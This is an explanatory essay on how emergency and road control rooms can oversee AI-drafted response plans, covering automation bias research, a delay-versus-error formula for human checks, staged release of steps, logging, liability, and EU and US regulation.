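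In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, participants moved further toward the AI's answer when they had to hurry, and wrong answers from the AI then reduced their accuracy more than hurrying alone would explain. But the AI also seemed to offset part of the accuracy lost to hurrying. So a hurried operator may do better with a draft plan than without one on most incidents, but worse on the few where the draft is wrong.

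Good advice from a model can help a great deal. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* reports that emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on X-rays of subtle collapsed lungs when they had AI assistance. It also notes that junior doctors tend to gain most from correct advice and lose most from incorrect advice. A control room that gave the system to new operators first, because they need the most help, would therefore also be giving it to the people least able to correct it.

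Correct advice can also fail to improve people's decisions. The best evidence comes from emergency dispatch, where up to 25 percent of cardiac arrests go unrecognized during the first call, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* reports a randomized trial with 5,242 calls in Copenhagen, where a program listened to emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher if it suspected a cardiac arrest. The program recognized significantly more arrests than dispatchers did alone, but its alerts did not significantly improve the dispatchers' recognition.

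### What makes people check

*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the Copenhagen program gave dispatchers no reasons for its alerts. Adding reasons can make decisions worse. When Bansal and colleagues tested explanations in 2021, on tasks such as judging reviews and answering law school admission questions, people became more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Likewise, if a response plan explains why it closes the left lane, an operator who would otherwise have checked the camera may accept the plan without looking. A short quote from the log is safer, because the operator can compare it with the instruction.

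*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes an experiment in which 150 people in Spain, who were members of the public rather than trained officials, judged the guilt of defendants with incorrect advice from a supposed AI system. They were more accurate when they made their own judgment before seeing the advice. It might also help operators to enter the direction, the blocked lane and whether anyone is hurt before they see the draft plan. This need not take extra time, since they can do it while the model is writing.

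Plans also have to be easy to correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct wrong suggestions from an AI if correcting them took extra effort. If an operator can accept a plan with one click but has to type a paragraph to correct a lane in it, the design encourages operators to approve wrong plans.

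According to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, heavy workload, complex tasks and time limits make automation bias more likely, and no method reliably eliminates it. An agency should therefore measure automation bias in its own control room.

A road agency could test its operators in much the same way that two intensive care studies tested physicians. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, physicians examined six simulated patients while an experimenter played the nurse and asked for a prescription. Some of the AI recommendations were safe and others unsafe. The agency could give each operator six simulated crashes, with a caller on the line, a one-minute limit and a serious error in two of the draft plans. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 38 physicians each completed a session of about an hour, so a similar test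 of a control room's staff would fit into a working week.

### How long a check may take

A check that catches errors also delays every plan, including the correct ones. Let r be the chance that the draft contains a harmful error, d the share of such errors that the check catches, and H the harm of acting on one, expressed in minutes of delay. Without a check, errors cost r × H minutes per incident on average. With a check lasting t minutes, every incident loses t, and the errors that slip through still cost r × (1 − d) × H. The check is worth its delay when

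r × d × H > t

Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of drafts contain a harmful error and the check catches 60 percent of those errors. If a typical error does as much harm as a 40-minute delay, the check can take up to 0.05 × 0.6 × 40 = 1.2 minutes before the delay it causes outweighs the harm it prevents. If a typical error does as much harm as a 200-minute delay, as a cordon that is far too small might, the limit is 6 minutes.

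False alarms lower the limit. If the check wrongly stops a share f of the sound drafts, and each false alarm takes c minutes to resolve, the condition becomes

r × d × H > t + (1 − r) × f × c

When H is 40, f is 10 percent and c is 3 minutes, false alarms waste about 0.3 minutes per incident, which lowers the limit from 1.2 to 0.9 minutes. If the check wrongly stops 40 percent of sound drafts, the limit is under four seconds, so the check is useless in practice.

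Automation bias also lowers the limit, because it reduces d, the share of errors the operator catches. If d is 20 percent and H is 40, the check justifies a delay of only 24 seconds. A longer check would be the wrong response if the operator spent the extra time rereading a plausible plan.

The formula shows whether a check is worthwhile, but not how long it should be. Suppose the first 30 seconds catch 40 percent of the errors and another minute catches 20 percent more. If H is 40, the first 30 seconds save 0.8 minutes and are worthwhile, but the additional minute saves only 0.4 minutes and is not. If H is 200, the additional minute saves two minutes, so the operator should spend it.

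An agency can estimate r from expert review and d from planted errors. H is harder to estimate because it requires measuring injuries and traffic jams on the same scale. The formula is more useful for a single step than for a whole plan, because the delay and the error then affect the same people. For example, delaying an ambulance by a minute and sending it to the wrong side of the freeway both harm the injured driver.

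### Releasing a plan in stages

Applying the formula to each step means releasing the plan in stages. Some steps are right under nearly any version of the facts, and someone can call them off if they turn out to be unnecessary. Holding these back for a full review would do more harm than good. Steps that depend on a doubtful fact or are hard to undo can wait for confirmation.

| When the step goes out | Examples | If no confirmation comes in time |
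|---|---|---|
| At once, after a quick check of the road and direction | Highway patrol; ambulance if anyone is hurt or nobody knows; "Crash ahead" on the signs | Send units to both directions if the direction is in doubt |
| After the operator confirms one fact | Naming the blocked lane on the signs; class of tow truck; detour | Use the agency's standing procedure |
| After someone at the scene or a specialist confirms | Reopening a lane; approaching a leak; cutting a damaged electric car | Keep the lane closed and people away |

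If a confirmation doesn't arrive, the system must fall back on a procedure that people have approved in advance, rather than treat silence as approval and send out the draft. It must do the same when a check fails or the software stops working. The agency has to choose this default separately for each step, because it is safe to leave a lane closed but dangerous not to send an ambulance.

The crash on the northbound freeway, with the injured driver's car stopped in the right lane, could then go as follows. The times are invented.

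| Time | Event | What goes out | What waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | A driver calls 911. The dispatcher reads back the road, direction and nearest exit, and the caller confirms them. | Ambulance and highway patrol | The rest of the plan |
| 8:01 | The record reaches the road control room. The operator enters the known facts while the model writes. | "Crash ahead" on the signs; maintenance crew | Lane, tow truck, detour |
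| 8:02 | The draft closes the left lane. The screen shows that the log has the car in the right lane. | Nothing new | Lane, tow truck, detour |
| 8:03 | The operator checks the camera and corrects the lane. | "Right lane blocked" on the signs | Tow truck, detour |
| 8:04 | A second caller reports liquid under the truck. The operator asks the patrol unit about it. | A warning to all crews to stay upwind | Any approach to the truck |
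| 8:06 | The two-minute limit passes without an answer. | Hazardous materials team, under the standing procedure | Any approach to the truck |
| 8:09 | A patrol officer takes command and reports a diesel leak and no dangerous cargo. | Fire engine; tow trucks of the right class | Reopening the lane |
| 8:45 | The updated draft reopens the right lane, but the cleanup crew is still in it. The commander refuses. | Nothing new | Reopening the lane |
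| 9:00 | The commander reports that the lane is clear, and the operator reads this back. | The lane reopens | Nothing |

The ambulance would have left at 8:09 at the earliest if it had waited until someone could confirm the whole plan. But if the control room had released the whole draft at 8:02, the signs would have directed traffic into the lane with the wreck. Checking the lane took the operator about a minute and delayed only the wording of the signs, and drivers already had a general warning.

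Staging doesn't protect against an error in a fact that every step depends on. If the caller had confirmed the wrong direction, the ambulance would have left for the wrong side at 8:00. The quick location check therefore comes first, even though it delays the ambulance by a few seconds.

### The screen, the read-back and the log

The screen should put doubtful items first. For the freeway crash at 8:02, the top line would be "Lane: draft has left, log has right," with the log entry and a button to open the camera. Details that several sources confirm can go further down. The agency has to limit the top of the screen to conflicts that could change an urgent step, so that operators don't start ignoring the warnings. The screen should not have a button that approves everything at once.

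Crews then have to receive the instructions correctly. In a read-back, the person who receives an instruction repeats it, and the sender confirms or corrects it. This catches a misheard exit number but not an error in the plan. If the plan names the wrong lane, a crew can repeat the instruction correctly and still close the wrong lane. An open question works better when the crew can see the scene. If the operator asks "Which lane is the car in?", the officer has to look, but if the operator asks "It's the left lane, right?", the officer may just say yes.

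The system should log the draft, each change, who approved the plan and how long the approval took. An operator can pick a reason for an override from a short list and add details after the incident. The system should also log approvals without changes, since an operator who approves a 12-step plan after two seconds probably hasn't read it.

A low number of overrides can mean that the plans are good or that operators aren't checking them. A later review can show which is true. Suppose operators correct serious errors in 10 of 1,000 plans, and reviewers then find serious errors in 8 of 200 plans chosen at random from the 990 that passed unchanged. That suggests about 40 of the 990 plans have serious errors, so the operators caught 10 of about 50, or about 20 percent. The agency can put this figure into the delay formula as d.

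### Who approves, and who answers for an error

The ambulance service, the road control room and the incident commander should each approve the parts of a plan that already fall under their authority. Having one person approve the whole plan would hide who actually made each decision. The screen should therefore send each service its own items and show which ones still need approval.

An operator who has 20 seconds to approve a plan, six open incidents and a screen that hides a conflict can't do much to prevent an error. It is fairer to hold operators responsible for ignoring a clear warning that they had time to read than for having approved the plan. The agency is responsible for staffing, time limits and the decision to use the system, and the developer for faults in the software and for limitations it failed to disclose.

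Courts may divide liability differently, and an injured person could spend years finding out who was at fault. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* proposes no-fault compensation for patients, partly because doctors can't be relied on to resist automation bias. A similar scheme for road incidents would pay victims sooner. Each error would need a separate investigation, since compensation alone gives nobody a reason to repair the system.

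### The law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it is used to evaluate emergency calls, or to dispatch or prioritise police, firefighters and medical aid. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include examples, but the Commission published them for consultation and may still change them.

A model that recommends which emergency crews to send to a crash would very probably be classified as high-risk. The draft guidelines classify a wildfire system that gives clear recommendations on staff allocation as high-risk, even though people still make the decisions. Adding a human approver doesn't change the classification. A program that only transcribes calls falls outside this high-risk use, and one that only arranges facts for the commander at the scene can be exempt. But if an agency connects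 such a program to one that writes dispatch instructions, the guidelines treat the two as one system.

A separate entry on the list covers safety components for road traffic, such as AI that adjusts traffic lights to traffic. Under the draft guidelines, this entry applies only if a member state has designated the road authority or operator as a critical entity. A system that plans detours could therefore be high-risk in one control room and not in another. A system that only sends tow trucks to breakdowns may fall outside both entries, depending on which services the country recognizes as emergency services.

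*Article 14* of the Act, published online by the European Commission, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it, and stop it in a safe state. For a dispatch system, a safe state has to mean that operators carry on with the standing procedure, because work can't stop altogether. The article requires confirmation by two people only for certain biometric identification systems, so a single operator may approve a dispatch.

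Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An operator who needs a supervisor's permission to reject a plan would hardly have that authority. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier criticize the uneven division of responsibility for automation bias between the companies that provide systems and the organizations that use them. This is a problem in a control room because the provider designs the warning but the agency decides how many incidents each operator handles.

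These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for postponing them. By then, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had come out. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, the duties apply to the listed uses, including emergency dispatch, from 2 December 2027. A system already in use before that date generally must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A public control room that starts using a system in 2027 could therefore have nearly three years before the duties apply to it.

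### Local oversight in the United States

American emergency centers are adopting AI under much more local control. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42 percent of 911 centers are using, piloting or evaluating it. The 740 emergency communications professionals surveyed thought centers should start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

Seattle's fire department began using AI on live medical calls in 2023. The program prompts dispatchers to send some callers to a nurse line. According to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026), the department had not addressed a 2019 memo warning of bias based on accents, disabilities and race, and experts now want it to suspend the system until there is a public evaluation. KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) reports that the city council is examining the system, and quotes a councilmember's demand for human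 involvement from end to end. But dispatchers were already involved, so it would be more useful to know how often they reject a wrong prompt. The council began its examination about three years after the system went live, whereas the European rules require a provider to meet the requirements before putting a new high-risk system into service.

### Dispatch without approval

Speed is the strongest argument for letting a system send help by itself. Suppose it sends 100 ambulances and 20 prove unnecessary. If an operator took a minute to review each one and caught half of the unnecessary trips, approval would prevent ten trips but delay 80 needed ambulances by a minute each. In a city with many free ambulances, those delays would outweigh the benefit. The Copenhagen trial also supports automation to some extent, because the program recognized cardiac arrests that dispatchers missed, and alerting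 the dispatchers wasn't enough for them to match it.

New Orleans already allows a narrow form of automation, though not automatic dispatch. According to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026), an AI tool there has answered some calls about crashes for about two years. It answers only when all human call-takers are busy and the caller is within about 200 meters of an already reported crash. If the caller is reporting something else, the tool passes the call to a person. Without the tool, these callers would wait in a queue, so that wait is the fair comparison.

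The argument against automatic dispatch is that a program would repeat errors that a person might notice. A system that misreads one interchange will send every ambulance there the wrong way until somebody intervenes. It may also do worse for callers with certain accents, which an overall accuracy figure would not show. In a county with one ambulance, an unnecessary trip can leave a dying patient without help. Even the New Orleans conditions do not rule out errors, because two crashes on opposite sides of a freeway can easily be within 200 meters of each other.

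These arguments support letting a system send extra help automatically, but not letting it withhold help. The system could send an ambulance to a reported injury without approval, but a person would have to approve cancelling one, diverting a caller to a nurse line or closing a call as a duplicate. The agency should also limit what the system can commit by itself, and should always require a dispatcher's agreement before it sends the last free ambulance in the area.
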